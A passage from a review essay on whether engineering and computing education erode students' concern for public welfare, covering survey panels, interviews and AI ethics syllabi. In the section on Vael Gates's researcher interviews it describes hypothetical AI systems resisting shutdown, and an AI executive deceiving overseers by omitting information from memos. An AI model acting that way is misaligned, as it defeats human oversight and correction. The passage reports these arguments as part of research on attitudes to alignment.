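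Asking students what makes a successful career is close to asking about the norms of engineering. A student who concludes that engineers get promoted without knowing how people use machines may be right, and may still wish it were otherwise. The answers about personal importance are closer to students' own values, and they changed less. Much of the change Cech recorded could therefore be students learning what their field rewards.

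The 2010 sample contains only students who stayed in engineering, so the falls in the table cannot be due to concerned students leaving. But in an interview with Hendren (2022), in *Sketch Model*, Cech said that first-years with strong commitments to public welfare were more likely than others to leave their engineering programmes. Average concern among engineering students therefore seems to have fallen both because individuals became less concerned and because concerned students were more likely to leave.

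The panel had no comparison group of students in other subjects. In remarks quoted by UMBC, a university in Maryland, Cech conceded that young adults may simply grow more cynical, and added that a degree that fails to counteract this is also a problem. That is a fair complaint about engineering colleges, but it is not evidence that they cause the decline.

### What happened at work

Becker and Geer saw idealism return among medical students as graduation approached. Cech found no such return among the students who took engineering jobs, whose concern for public welfare eighteen months after graduation was about the same as at the end of college, or slightly lower.

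This could mean that college had changed them permanently. They could equally have been adjusting to their situation, because an engineering firm may reward much the same outlook as an engineering department.

### What the programmes emphasised

Students also rated how important several topics were to their programme, on a scale from 1 to 4. In the first year, foundations in mathematics and science averaged 3.73, policy implications of engineering 2.91, and ethical and social issues 2.81. By the third year, the rating for ethical and social issues had risen to 2.95. Students came to care a little less about professional responsibilities while seeing slightly more emphasis on ethics in their programme.

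Cech's main evidence that programmes matter is a comparison of individual students. Those who early on perceived more emphasis on ethical and social issues later rated all four beliefs higher. Cech reports that each extra step of perceived emphasis went with later ratings a quarter to a third of a step higher. The 2010 paper calls the relationship causal.

That is more than the data can support. The 2010 models hold the college constant, so they mostly compare students at the same college who described it differently. Some of these students were in different departments, but others presumably sat through the same lectures. A student who cares about ethics is likely to notice when a lecturer mentions it, and to go on caring. In the same models, perceived emphasis did not predict the change in "understanding how people use machines", the belief that fell most. The models of the two combined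 scales explained only about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in how much students changed.

Cech also found that students who thought their programme's emphasis on ethics had dropped since the first year ended up with higher social consciousness. She suggests that they had noticed the neglect and resisted it. The result may also have arisen because students who gave their programme a high rating at the start had the most room to lower it, and those students tended to score higher on social consciousness anyway.

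### Three beliefs that keep public welfare out

Cech attributes the decline to engineering's "culture of disengagement", in which people treat public welfare as peripheral to real engineering. She argues that three beliefs sustain this culture.

Depoliticization is the belief that engineers can and should keep social and political matters out of technical work. Cech gave Hendren the example of an exam question about water pressure in pipes, in which the student receives the measurements and calculates a number. The question could have been why the pressure is a problem, and the answer might be that wealthier areas have been drawing off the water. A student who solves a few hundred questions like the first will probably conclude that who gets the water is not an engineer's concern, even if no lecturer ever says so. Machine-learning exercises often have the same form, in which students receive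 a dataset and have to reduce the error.

The second belief, technical/social dualism, is that technical and social skills are separate and that technical skills are worth more. Cech describes an instructor who tells the class that he has to teach some technical writing and covers it in a single module, so the students understand that it counts for little.

Meritocratic ideology is the belief that talent and effort explain success and that the reward system is fair. Cech (2013), in *The (Mis)Framing of Social Justice*, recalls giving a presentation on affirmative action in her undergraduate engineering ethics course. A classmate scoffed that "poor people are only poor because they are lazy and stupid", and most of the class laughed and nodded. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask whether a design excludes poor people.

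The culture can persist even if few people sincerely hold these beliefs. Cech argues that students and teachers who privately care about social justice sustain it just as well if they don't raise the subject in class. One student she quotes wanted to learn more about the consequences of technology and said of her degree, "Really, we're just doing the technical stuff". Vaidyanathan suggested something similar about medical students who keep quiet because they think their peers disagree with them.

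The habit can also produce bad engineering. In *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an interview published by the National Society of Professional Engineers, Cech describes a laboratory that was building facial recognition software to help autistic children read emotions. When students from a lower-income school visited, several could not get it to work, and one said it didn't work on Black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to try it on anyone else.

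The three beliefs are a plausible but untested explanation of the panel results. Neither the ratings of programme emphasis nor the questions about public welfare measure whether a student thinks that engineering is apolitical or that society is fair.

Cech also argues that a separate ethics course can make matters worse, since it teaches students that ethics is separate from engineering. *Defining a Successful Engineering Career* (Frye and Streiner, 2026) offers some indirect support. Frye and Streiner asked 1,675 first-year students at seven universities in the United States, the Netherlands and China her three career questions. Students who had been taught ethics within other classes rated all three items higher, while a general ethics or philosophy course made no detectable difference to any of them. But the study surveyed each student only once and relied on students to report what they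 had been taught. Country had a stronger association with the answers than any kind of ethics teaching did, with American students giving the highest ratings and Dutch students the lowest. Much of what such questions measure is evidently in place before a degree has had time to affect it.

### A later panel without the decline

*Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) provides the best check on Cech's result. The researchers surveyed first-semester students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue in autumn 2015, and surveyed them again in 2017 and early 2019. Of the 757 students who started, 226 answered all three surveys.

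A partial replication of Cech's study used a social consciousness scale made of four items nearly identical to those in the original. Among the 278 students who answered the first and last surveys, the average barely changed, from 2.97 to 2.95. In Cech's larger sample, it had fallen from 2.94 to 2.74.

Their other measures held steady or improved. In every survey, students ranked health and safety first among seven considerations in engineering work, but "social" considerations last. Scores on a scale of moral disengagement, which measures how readily people excuse bad conduct, did not change. By the final survey, more students rejected the statement that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. More also rejected the idea that risky uses of new technologies, such as social networking sites, are completely the responsibility of the people who use them. This was the survey item closest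 to the topic of AI misuse.

The average score on a test of ethics knowledge and judgement rose slightly, from 5.6 to 5.9 correct answers out of eight. In one question, a consulting engineer called Jean finds that a new plant could contaminate the local water more severely than previously estimated. Her client tells her to leave this out of a public presentation to the county commission. The correct answer is that Jean should end her contract, and sharing the findings at the presentation counts as wrong. Students who improve on such questions have learned what professional examiners expect, which may differ from what the people who drink the water would want.

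### Why the two panels disagree

The changes in social consciousness differ by about 0.18 of a step, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is more than twice the standard error, even when the standard error is calculated cautiously, as if different students had answered each panel's first and last surveys.

Differences in the questions explain part of the disagreement. The main one is that Howland and colleagues did not ask Cech's three career questions, two of which produced her largest declines. The social consciousness items match closely, but their response options differ. Cech's scale ran up to "very important", while the later one put "very important" at 3 and "essential" at 4. The later students therefore probably began with more concern than Cech's, despite the similar averages. It is harder to see how the labels could explain why concern fell among Cech's students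 but stayed flat among the later ones.

The difference in period is a better-supported explanation. In Cech's 2010 figures, the importance students placed on promoting racial understanding fell by 0.39, nearly half of the combined fall across the four items. In the later panel, it rose. Howland and colleagues point out that their study spanned the 2016 presidential election and an intense national argument about race. News events could explain much of the difference between the studies, but news about race does not obviously explain why the other three items also did not decline in the later panel.

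The colleges also differed. MIT dominated Cech's larger sample, while Mines and Purdue supplied almost four-fifths of the students who completed the later study. Cech told NSPE that her results held at all four of her colleges, which is evidence against attributing them to a single elite institution, but all four are in one state. *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes a plan to ask Cech's original survey questions every year from autumn 2025 at five California State University campuses, which have far fewer white and wealthy students. The results should show whether the decline on the career questions was specific to Cech's colleges and period.

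Dropout is the remaining possible explanation for the difference between the later panel's results and Cech's. Only 37 per cent of the later panel's starting group answered both the first and the last survey. For the whole group to have declined as much as Cech's students did, the missing 63 per cent would have needed an average fall of about 0.3 of a step, one and a half times the fall she found. Howland and colleagues found that students who completed every survey had started with much the same scores as those who did not. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show how the missing students' scores changed afterwards. Many at Brigham Young had left on church missions, which is little indication of their interest in ethics. Others had left engineering, and Cech's finding about leavers suggests that some of them may have been the most concerned.

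The later panel makes it hard to maintain the general claim that engineering education erodes concern for the public. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that students at four Massachusetts colleges in the mid-2000s came to see social understanding as less useful to an engineering career. It is also unclear whether the later panel's views remain steady after college. In 2021, *Early Career Engineers’ Views of Ethics and Social Responsibility*, by Claussen, Jesiek and colleagues, described a plan to question the same people again in their first years of work or graduate study.

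### Students who stay and students who leave

Students can give "helping others" the same rating in their fourth year as in their first but mean something different by it. Repeated interviews are better than ratings at detecting this change.

Rulifson and Bielefeldt (2017), in *Motivations to Leave Engineering*, asked whether students who want to help people leave engineering because their courses seldom present it as a socially responsible profession. They studied 34 students, and their wider project interviewed students repeatedly over four years of college. Those who did not leave mostly came to share a basic view of an engineer's duties, which centred on keeping people safe and making society better overall. They became less concerned with improving the lives of marginalised and disadvantaged people, and some came to see loyalty to a company as important.

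The interviews also suggest where these views came from. Students mentioned required ethics classes, design projects, volunteering before college, family values and groups such as Engineers Without Borders. Technical courses and internships sometimes narrowed their sense of what an engineer is responsible for.

This narrowing could reconcile some of the survey results. Students who converge on safety would keep ranking health and safety first, as they did in the later panel, and "social" considerations last. The interviews can suggest such a pattern, but they included too few students to show how common it is.

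The analogy with AI is uncomfortable for people worried about either kind of harm. A trainee who comes to see responsibility only as making sure "the system must not fail" might take accidents seriously but lose interest in whom a working system disadvantages. It is unclear whether that trainee would count a model that resists correction as a failure.

### Computing students at Georgia Tech

Many people who build AI studied computer science, and panel studies of engineering students may not represent them well. In *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students*, Kreth, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 982 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology who were finishing their degrees between 2017 and 2021, including 184 computing majors. The students answered 44 questions, in three groups, on a scale from 1 to 7.

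Computing students scored below the average for all students on every measure. The gap was widest for "professional connectedness", the sense that having professional skills creates a moral obligation to help others. Computing students averaged 4.84 on this measure, compared with 5.28 for the whole sample. After adjustment for gender, ethnicity and whether a student's parents had been to college, engineering students scored 0.36 higher than computing students on it, and science students scored 0.79 higher. Students outside science and technology also scored higher than computing students on professional connectedness, but slightly lower on professional development.

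Men scored lower than women throughout, and the gap in professional connectedness was about half a step among computing students. Seventy per cent of the computing majors were men, compared with 48 per cent of the whole sample. The adjusted figures show that this larger share of men explains some, but not all, of the field's low average.

Computing students in the sample still leaned towards accepting an obligation to help, since their average of 4.84 is above the middle of the scale.

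The survey also can't show that computing courses lowered anybody's score, because it questioned students only once, at the end of their degrees. Kreth and colleagues note that engineering students in different specialties already differ when they arrive at college, so people who feel less of this obligation may be more likely to choose computing. Only 8.9 per cent of the students invited gave usable answers, all at one university. If students who care about social responsibility were more likely to finish a long questionnaire about it, every group's average is too high, and nobody knows whether the bias was equal across subjects.

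### Practising engineers and the training they remember

The student panels stop soon after graduation. To study what lasts, Cech and Finelli (2024), in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, asked a representative sample of practising engineers in the United States where, if anywhere, they had received training in their public welfare responsibilities.

Engineers who remembered such training from their engineering classes were more likely to understand their duty to protect the public and to see ethical responsibilities as important in their own jobs. Goldenkoff and Cech report in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* that these engineers were also 30 per cent more likely than those with no such training to have noticed ethical issues at work, and 52 per cent more likely to have done something about an issue that concerned them. Engineers can hardly act on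 an issue they haven't noticed, so the second figure probably includes much of the first. If both figures compare simple probabilities, then among engineers who had noticed an issue, those with training were only about 17 per cent more likely to act.

Training at work, in professional societies or in other parts of college predicted comparatively little. In *Educating People-First Engineers*, a University of Michigan interview with both researchers, Cech suggests this is because teaching the subject inside the major shows students that it matters to the job. Companies, by contrast, have reasons not to train employees to question what the company is doing, and many engineers never join a professional society. Only about a third of the engineers had received the training in their engineering degrees, and nearly a third had never received it anywhere. Yet 17 per cent had faced an ethical concern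 serious enough to make them think about leaving their job.

This result appears to support Merton's side of the argument about professional training, because something learned in school seems to survive years of work. It also runs against Freidson's view that a doctor's workplace matters more than their education. Two features of the survey limit what we can conclude from this result.

One possible explanation is that acting on an issue makes people remember their training. An engineer who once reported a dangerous fault has had reason to think back to the lecture on reporting faults, while a colleague who sat through the same lecture and never needed it may have forgotten that it took place. The survey results would then look as if training had led people to act.

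The other is self-selection. Some engineers took an ethics elective, or picked a college known for teaching ethics, because they already cared about the public. They might have noticed and acted on just as many issues without that teaching.

Faulty memory should also inflate the result for workplace training, since an engineer who has acted on a problem would also recall the company's ethics session. That result was weak, so memory alone probably does not explain the stronger result for classes. Self-selection still could, because students often choose their courses, whereas an employer can require everyone to attend a training session, whether or not they care about ethics.

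An earlier and smaller survey, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape…* (Cech, Finelli and colleagues, 2022), avoids the difficulty that engineers in different jobs meet different problems. It gave each of 120 employed engineers one of four ethical dilemmas, chosen at random. Those who recalled training as undergraduates were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work, to feel uncomfortable about reporting it, or to believe that colleagues might respect them less if they did. The question about colleagues is valuable because it measures the norm directly, which few of these studies do. But the engineers were not randomly assigned to training, so self-selection remains a problem here too.

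All the evidence in favour of teaching ethics inside technical courses relies on people's own accounts of what they were taught. Cech's students described their programme's emphasis, Frye and Streiner's first-years described their past classes, and the practising engineers described training from years before. People who care about ethics may be more likely to notice and remember being taught it. Researchers could avoid this problem by using college records of which courses students took, or by assigning the teaching at random.

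### The missing questions about alignment

None of these studies asked about alignment concerns. Cech's students started college in 2003, and the phrase "understanding how people use machines" rests on the assumption that people are the ones using them. The later panel's item on risky technologies rests on the same assumption. Georgia Tech's questions are about helping people in need. The engineers who recalled their training answered questions about public welfare in general. Only the engineering master's students, in separate interviews, discussed AI itself.

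Measuring social consciousness does not replace the missing question about alignment, because a student can take social harms seriously and dismiss alignment, or the reverse. The studies also leave out doctoral students, who spend years in research groups where attitudes to alignment could form.

Cech's questionnaire could help fill the gap. In it, students rate what matters to a successful career and, separately, what matters to them personally. A panel of AI students could rate the importance of knowing whether a model would accept correction in the same two ways. If the career rating fell over the degree while the personal rating held steady, the students would still have the concern but would have learned that their field does not reward it.

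## What students and researchers say in interviews

In interviews, students can explain how they came to hold a view, which a survey rating doesn't record. A student who rates ethics as unimportant to a successful career can repeat what a lecturer said, or describe the job application that led her to think so. Interviews are also useful for learning how people express a norm and what happens to someone who breaks it. They can't establish how common the norm is, because most interviewers talk to a few dozen volunteers at most. They also can't establish that training produced it, since a student may blame her degree for an attitude she already had when she started.

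### Engineering students who worry about AI

For *Left on their Own*, Goldenkoff and Cech (2024) interviewed 62 second-year master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university in the American Midwest. They spoke to 37 students in spring 2022 and 25 in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched. Nearly all the students had done internships, and just under half had held a full-time job between degrees, so many could compare what they heard in class with what they had seen at work.

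The students named many AI risks. Some objected that companies train models on the work of artists and authors without paying them. Others worried about bias, and one pointed out that a model trained on data from white men may work badly for everyone else. They also mentioned home assistants that listen all the time, credit scores that nobody can explain, and the electricity that companies use for small gains in performance. They worried most about how people would use the technology, including for military killing, scams, cheating at university, and spreading false information.

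Goldenkoff and Cech report no student worries about alignment. One student took the opposite view, that AI will become a tool for people to "coexist with". The interviews covered engineers' responsibilities, ethical issues and, in 2023, generative AI, so students could have raised a fear of losing control of AI, but they weren't specifically prompted to. Alignment may have been part of these students' null curriculum, or they may have known about it but thought of more immediate harms first.

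Many students first said they knew how to report a problem. One man with a job said he would go to his managers, whom he trusted. When asked to suppose that they weren't receptive, he said he was "probably not" equipped to know what to do next. Most students became similarly unsure when they imagined a manager dismissing their concern. More than half said they felt ill-equipped to handle an ethical problem, and often they had never considered that they might face one. Another man asked, "Who in the world do you send this information to?" and added that he didn't really care about contacting anyone.

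The follow-up question about the manager is more informative than the general one about feeling prepared, because it shows that some of the students' confidence depended on having a decent boss. Most of the students could not describe the step that the American engineering code requires at this point, which is to notify the proper authority. Unlike the medical students who recognised ethical problems on the wards but felt too junior to act, many of the engineering students did not know what acting would involve.

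### Leaving it to the legal team

The students also described where they had learned that ethics was someone else's responsibility. One woman said that in her undergraduate degree, people with technical knowledge counted as good engineers whether or not they were ethical, because there was "another team, the legal team that looked after it". A student can absorb this norm about the division of labour without coming to think that ethics is unimportant. Others said ethics was the job of human resources or government regulators. Some said they were too junior to influence a project, or that their specialism was too abstract to hurt anybody.

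Students said their departments treated ethics as a "soft skill", worth less than technical knowledge. Several described ethics classes as a box to tick or an easy course. One said that, as an engineer, he would be "furious" to pay for an ethics class. But two thirds of the students wanted more training in AI ethics, including some who described their department's indifference most sharply. One man reported a culture of "who cares?" and hoped that culture would go away.

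Goldenkoff and Cech conclude that the curriculum's priorities shaped students' professional values, but their interviews don't establish this. They spoke to each student only once, and the two thirds who wanted more training had evidently not adopted the attitude they saw around them. Nearly three-quarters of the students had grown up outside the United States, so much of the undergraduate teaching they criticised probably took place in other countries, not at the university where they were interviewed.

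Only about 12 per cent of the students invited took part. The invitation described a study of engineering education and the engineering profession, which should have limited how many joined because they cared about ethics. Even so, we cannot know whether two thirds of the whole class would have asked for more training.

### How ethics falls outside the job

For *"Not my Priority"*, Darling-Wolf and Patitsas (2024) interviewed eight computer science undergraduates at McGill University in Montreal. They used Lave and Wenger's idea that newcomers learn by taking part in a group's work, and asked about life both inside and outside the classroom. The students disagreed about how important ethics is, but agreed that it brings no reward in their courses, extracurricular activities or job prospects.

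Together, those two findings suggest how a student who cares about ethics could still not see it as part of being a computer scientist. Suppose she has a free evening and can either read about the harms of facial recognition or practise the programming puzzles that employers set in job interviews. The puzzles help her get an internship, and the internship makes other people treat her as a computer scientist. After three years of such evenings, she may care about facial recognition as much as ever, but as an interest for her own time, like politics or music. If a colleague then raises it in a design meeting, she may feel that it is off topic.

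Darling-Wolf and Patitsas call this occupational closure, meaning that members of an occupation protect its rewards by controlling who and what belongs in it. They argue that keeping ethics outside computing also keeps out work from other disciplines and people from marginalised groups. The eight students can describe the boundary they perceive, but their accounts are poor evidence about whom it excludes. Eight is also a small sample for judging how widely students share that perception. Even if all eight agreed that ethics goes unrewarded, and if they had been a random sample, nearly a third of McGill's computing students could still have disagreed.

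Students elsewhere give a similar account. Sarder and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 students at the University of Colorado Boulder who were about to graduate with computing degrees. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) cites those interviews as showing that it was hard to get students to value ethics because they thought employers didn't. Even if the students are wrong about employers, they will prepare for the job interviews they expect.

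Abdalla and colleagues compared students' worries with where they had applied to work. In a survey with space for written answers, 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States listed the companies they had applied to. They then said how much they minded their work serving purposes such as military projects, invasion of privacy or damage to the environment. If someone objected to military work but had applied to a company with military contracts, the next question was about the conflict.

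Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Those whose ethical views conflicted with their choice of employer often said that they needed or wanted the money, or that ethical employers were impossible to find. One would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. People who give such reasons still hold the ethical standard and are excusing an exception to it. They are at an earlier stage than a medical student who has decided that the standard was naive. Some respondents may not see a conflict, since a student who objects to weapons can reasonably think that working on a company's email service is acceptable.

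The respondents all attended institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. Their answers show that a student can take the classes, stay concerned and still treat the job search as a separate matter. The teaching may still have had an effect, because nobody knows where the same students would have applied without it.

### Programmes that reward the opposite

In *Resisting and assisting engagement with public welfare in engineering education*, Niles, Contreras and colleagues (2020) studied two engineering programmes that make public welfare central to their teaching. If students leave ethics out because nobody rewards it, programmes like these, which do reward it, should solve the problem. The researchers interviewed 26 students and carried out 60 observations of classes, presentations, programme events and social groups. The observations help to check the interviews, because students in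 such programmes know what they are supposed to say to an interviewer.

Students still had difficulty defining themselves as engineers, defending that identity, and justifying non-technical work as relevant to engineering. A student who spent a month asking residents where their street floods, for instance, might have to explain why that was engineering and not social work. Students also found it hard to bring a community's own knowledge into a project, which meant accepting that engineers were not the only experts, and they were uncomfortable with ethical questions that had no definite answer.

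The students felt the need to defend their identity as engineers, so they had evidently met the usual idea of an engineer somewhere, perhaps at school, through friends in other departments or from employers. This suggests that a department may not be able to change the norm by changing its own courses. The two programmes may still have achieved something, since students in ordinary programmes may never do the kind of work that needs defending. In a related article, *Integrating Social Justice and Political Engagement into Engineering*, Niles, Roudbari and Contreras (2020) conclude that teaching the social and technical sides of engineering together may improve ethics but doesn't necessarily do so.

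The same boundary would affect some kinds of work on AI risk more than others. A doctoral student who measures whether a model resists correction uses the ordinary methods of machine learning, and her colleagues can recognise her work as research. Someone who asks who should have the authority to switch the model off has a harder time getting that recognition. If that is right, computing departments could come to respect alignment concerns as a technical problem while still excluding their political side.

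### Ninety-seven researchers and two arguments

The largest set of interviews on alignment concerns comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Gates (2022) spoke to AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and early March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, there were 97 interviewees. Of these, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five were recommended. Nearly half of the 97 were students, including 38 doctoral students.

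The low response rate weakens the benefit of selecting people at random. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of those contacted through the conferences responded, so getting 92 interviews would have meant writing to more than 1,800 people. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted people who were already worried. Gates thought it favoured "friendly, sociable people" with time to spare.

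Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, because they can't achieve their goals once they are off. As an example, Gates described an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and might learn to write memos that leave out whatever would lead people to stop it.

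| Argument | Researchers who answered | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will miss their designers' intentions | 95 | 55 | 58 | at least 18 |
| Systems will resist being shut off | 91 | 55 | 51 | at least 15 |

The last column is calculated from the others. The counts of people who called an argument valid and invalid add up to more than the number who answered, so some must have said both. About one in five researchers called the first argument both valid and invalid within an hour. The share who accepted it is 58 per cent if these people are included and 39 per cent if they are not. Many of them probably had not acquired a settled belief about it during training. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

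Gates also argued with the researchers. When they said that humans would oversee the system, Gates replied that the system might think better than its overseers and deceive them. The interviews therefore show how researchers defend a position when a friendly stranger challenges it, but answers late in a conversation partly reflect how persuasive Gates was. One person, who knew what the project was about, sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the classifications. Eighty-three researchers let Gates publish their anonymised transcripts, so others can sort those answers again.

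### The objections that came up again and again

Some researchers thought that developers would solve alignment as part of making AI work. Gates found this puzzling and doubted that companies would have enough reason to get alignment exactly right. Other researchers said that developers would test a system before releasing it and fix whatever went wrong. The second argument is partly a reply to this, because a developer can't easily repair a system that can anticipate the repair and has a reason to prevent it.

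Another common reply was that people have alignment problems too, since parents, voters and company directors all want different things, and that society copes. Gates answered that most people have little power, and that humans share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI's values could be far stranger. Researchers also said that nobody would write a reward function, the formula that scores what a system does, in such a dangerous way.

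Gates was more sympathetic to the objection that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer to being built. Someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s could have done little about it because they didn't know what methods AI would use. The strength of this objection depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. Seventeen interviewees thought misuse was a bigger problem than alignment, and 11 thought other threats to humanity were more serious. Some researchers mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the weeks of the interviews.

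Answers also varied by research area. Among computer vision researchers, 57 per cent never called the first argument valid, compared with 30 per cent in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers meet small versions of the problem in their work. Gates's example was a boat in a racing game that earned points by circling to collect bonuses and never finished the course. Such experience could explain the gap without any pressure from colleagues. The gap could also reflect selection, or chance, since each group had only about 20 people and Gates compared a dozen areas.

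### Whose problem it is

Researchers who accepted an argument usually didn't want to work on alignment as a result. Of the 55 who gave an answer about working on it, 30 said no and 13 were interested but had reservations. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, so the full sample was probably less interested than these figures suggest. Those who said no often felt that alignment was not their problem, or that they were too far from the forefront of the field to contribute. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems first. Those who were interested wanted a specific research question and some incentive to pursue it.

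These are sensible things for a doctoral student to want, since she has to publish on a topic her supervisor can judge. But like the master's students who talked about the legal team, a doctoral student could agree that a danger was real and believe that other people were responsible for dealing with it. One researcher had tried working on long-term safety and found it depressing because they could find nobody else doing it.

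Gates also asked researchers how they would change their colleagues' views of AI. This comes closer to measuring a norm than any question about the arguments. Of the 41 who answered, 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, and 10 would change nothing. If the 18 are typical, some of them probably have colleagues who privately wish the same about them. Vaidyanathan described a similar situation among medical students. But fewer than half of the researchers in Gates's study answered the question, and the count groups bias and privacy with alignment.

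### What the researchers said months later

In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had caused them to do something new at work.

About half of the researchers said that an hour's conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is unusual for such a short conversation, and it suggests that many had not thought much about these arguments before. It doesn't show that they became more worried, because the researchers weren't asked which way their beliefs had changed, and someone who became more confident that the argument was weak could also have answered yes. Those who had called the first argument valid were less likely to report a lasting effect (45 per cent) than the rest (about 60 per cent).

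The answers about action are just as hard to interpret. Of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research, with reservations, 11 answered, and none had done anything new. All 12 people who had acted had either turned down the idea of doing alignment research or given no answer about it. They may have made smaller changes, such as adding a safety check to an existing project. Everyone was also answering the person who had interviewed and paid them, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else.

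Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41 per cent) said they had changed their minds about something during the interview. That figure is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Even if none of the others had, the share would still be about a quarter.

### Testimony from inside the field

Gates asked little about how researchers had come to their views, but some researchers have written about this themselves. David Krueger entered AI research around the start of the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which came to dominate the field after 2012. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment for *New Scientist*, he recalls that he already knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist being shut down, and assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying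 about it.

After ten years in the field, Krueger believes that researchers have dismissed AI risk mainly for cultural and historical reasons. He says they had lived through several waves of hype that came to nothing. By 2012 most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in matching human intelligence, and worked on narrow tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the danger again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, though the researchers often didn't know the arguments.

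He also recalls that the reaction had softened by about 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision or some other topic. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, politely avoiding any discussion of his beliefs. If his memory is right, the norm had changed from ridicule to tolerance in a few years. A newcomer could now say she worked on AI safety, but nobody felt obliged to consider whether she was right.

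Krueger's account of himself is the most useful part of this testimony. As a newcomer, he took his seniors' calm as evidence that they had examined the question. A generation of students could learn to dismiss a danger this way without hearing any argument for dismissing it, and their calm would then reassure the next generation. His explanation of his colleagues' views deserves more caution, because he argues publicly that AI could cause human extinction and so has a motive to attribute their doubts to culture. After decades of failed predictions, it was also reasonable in 2012 to expect human-level AI to be a long way off, even though progress since then has been very fast.

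Gates's interviews allow a rough check on the claim about ignorance. Most of the researchers had not heard of AI alignment. About 25 of the 39 who had heard of it (roughly 64 per cent) called the first argument valid, compared with about 30 of the 57 or so who hadn't (roughly 53 per cent). A difference this small could be due to chance. Not knowing the term seems to explain little of the disagreement, though researchers who know the term may not know the arguments behind it.

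Researchers who heard the arguments early and still reject them tend to state their opinions without writing about how they formed them. They have less reason to, since for them nothing much happened. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared the fear of dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The remark shows how remote he thinks the danger is, but not how he came to think so. The 40 people in Gates's sample who answered but never called the first argument valid expressed their doubts more fully. Most of them are anonymous, and they were explaining why they thought the argument failed, not who had taught them to think so.

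### Watching people at work

An ethnographer who spends months in a research group can notice things its members would not think to mention, such as who goes quiet when a student asks about misuse. A few ethnographers have studied how people learn and practise computing. Breslin (2018) used observation and interviews in an undergraduate computer science programme in Singapore to describe how students learn to turn the world into technical problems they can solve. Cech attributes a similar habit to engineering exams.

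For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) observed and interviewed scientists in several computer vision laboratories. He followed them as they combined separate pieces of software into a working model, agreed on standards for a benchmark dataset and adapted other people's models to local needs. Even the scientists found the finished models opaque, and they made sense of them by talking them over. Newcomers who join those conversations presumably learn which odd results need an explanation and which they can ignore. A warning sign of dangerous behaviour would at first look like any other odd result. Engdahl studied how the scientists get models to work, though, not how they come to regard risk.

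Nobody appears to have published an ethnography of an AI research group in which the researcher watched students raise risks and returned after they had chosen their next projects. There also appear to be no published interviews from 2025 or 2026 in which AI doctoral students describe how they learned what to worry about. The closest evidence is Gates's interviews with 38 doctoral students in early 2022, when a student could still finish a degree in machine learning without having used a chatbot that worked well.

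## What courses, papers and conferences teach by what they reward

The McGill students said in interviews that ethics brings no reward in their courses or in the job market. Syllabi, published papers and conference rules offer a partial check on such accounts, because nobody wrote them to answer an interviewer's questions. A syllabus is part of the formal curriculum, but the hidden curriculum also leaves evidence, such as which courses a degree requires and which papers a conference rejects.

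### Who teaches AI ethics

Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, examined 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities, from a list crowd-sourced by Casey Fiesler. Computer science departments taught 83 of the courses. Computer science, engineering and mathematics together accounted for 44 per cent, and the humanities, social sciences, law and business for 52 per cent. Raji and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Fiesler and colleagues as showing that most such courses come from within computing. Their own list doesn't support this, although computing students may mostly take the course their own department offers.

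Thirty-five of the 254 courses, about one in seven, were compulsory, mostly for computer science students. The share of students who take a compulsory course could be much higher, because a required lecture reaches a whole year group, while an optional seminar might reach fifteen people who were already interested.

Raji and colleagues argue that each discipline teaches AI ethics as if the others had nothing to offer. They had access to the full syllabus for only 84 courses. They found only one course that introduced computing students to methods from the humanities and social sciences, and none that explicitly planned a discussion of the limits of its own discipline's approach. A few computing courses consisted mainly of technical projects or problem sets. However, lecturers may discuss the limits of computational thinking without listing it in the syllabus.

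Computing courses often used *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. Courses in the humanities and social sciences favoured books such as Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*. According to Raji and colleagues, the computing readings tended to treat ethical problems as questions of engineering responsibility or of controlling a system that has unintended consequences. The other readings focused on the people who make decisions about algorithms and the people those decisions affect.

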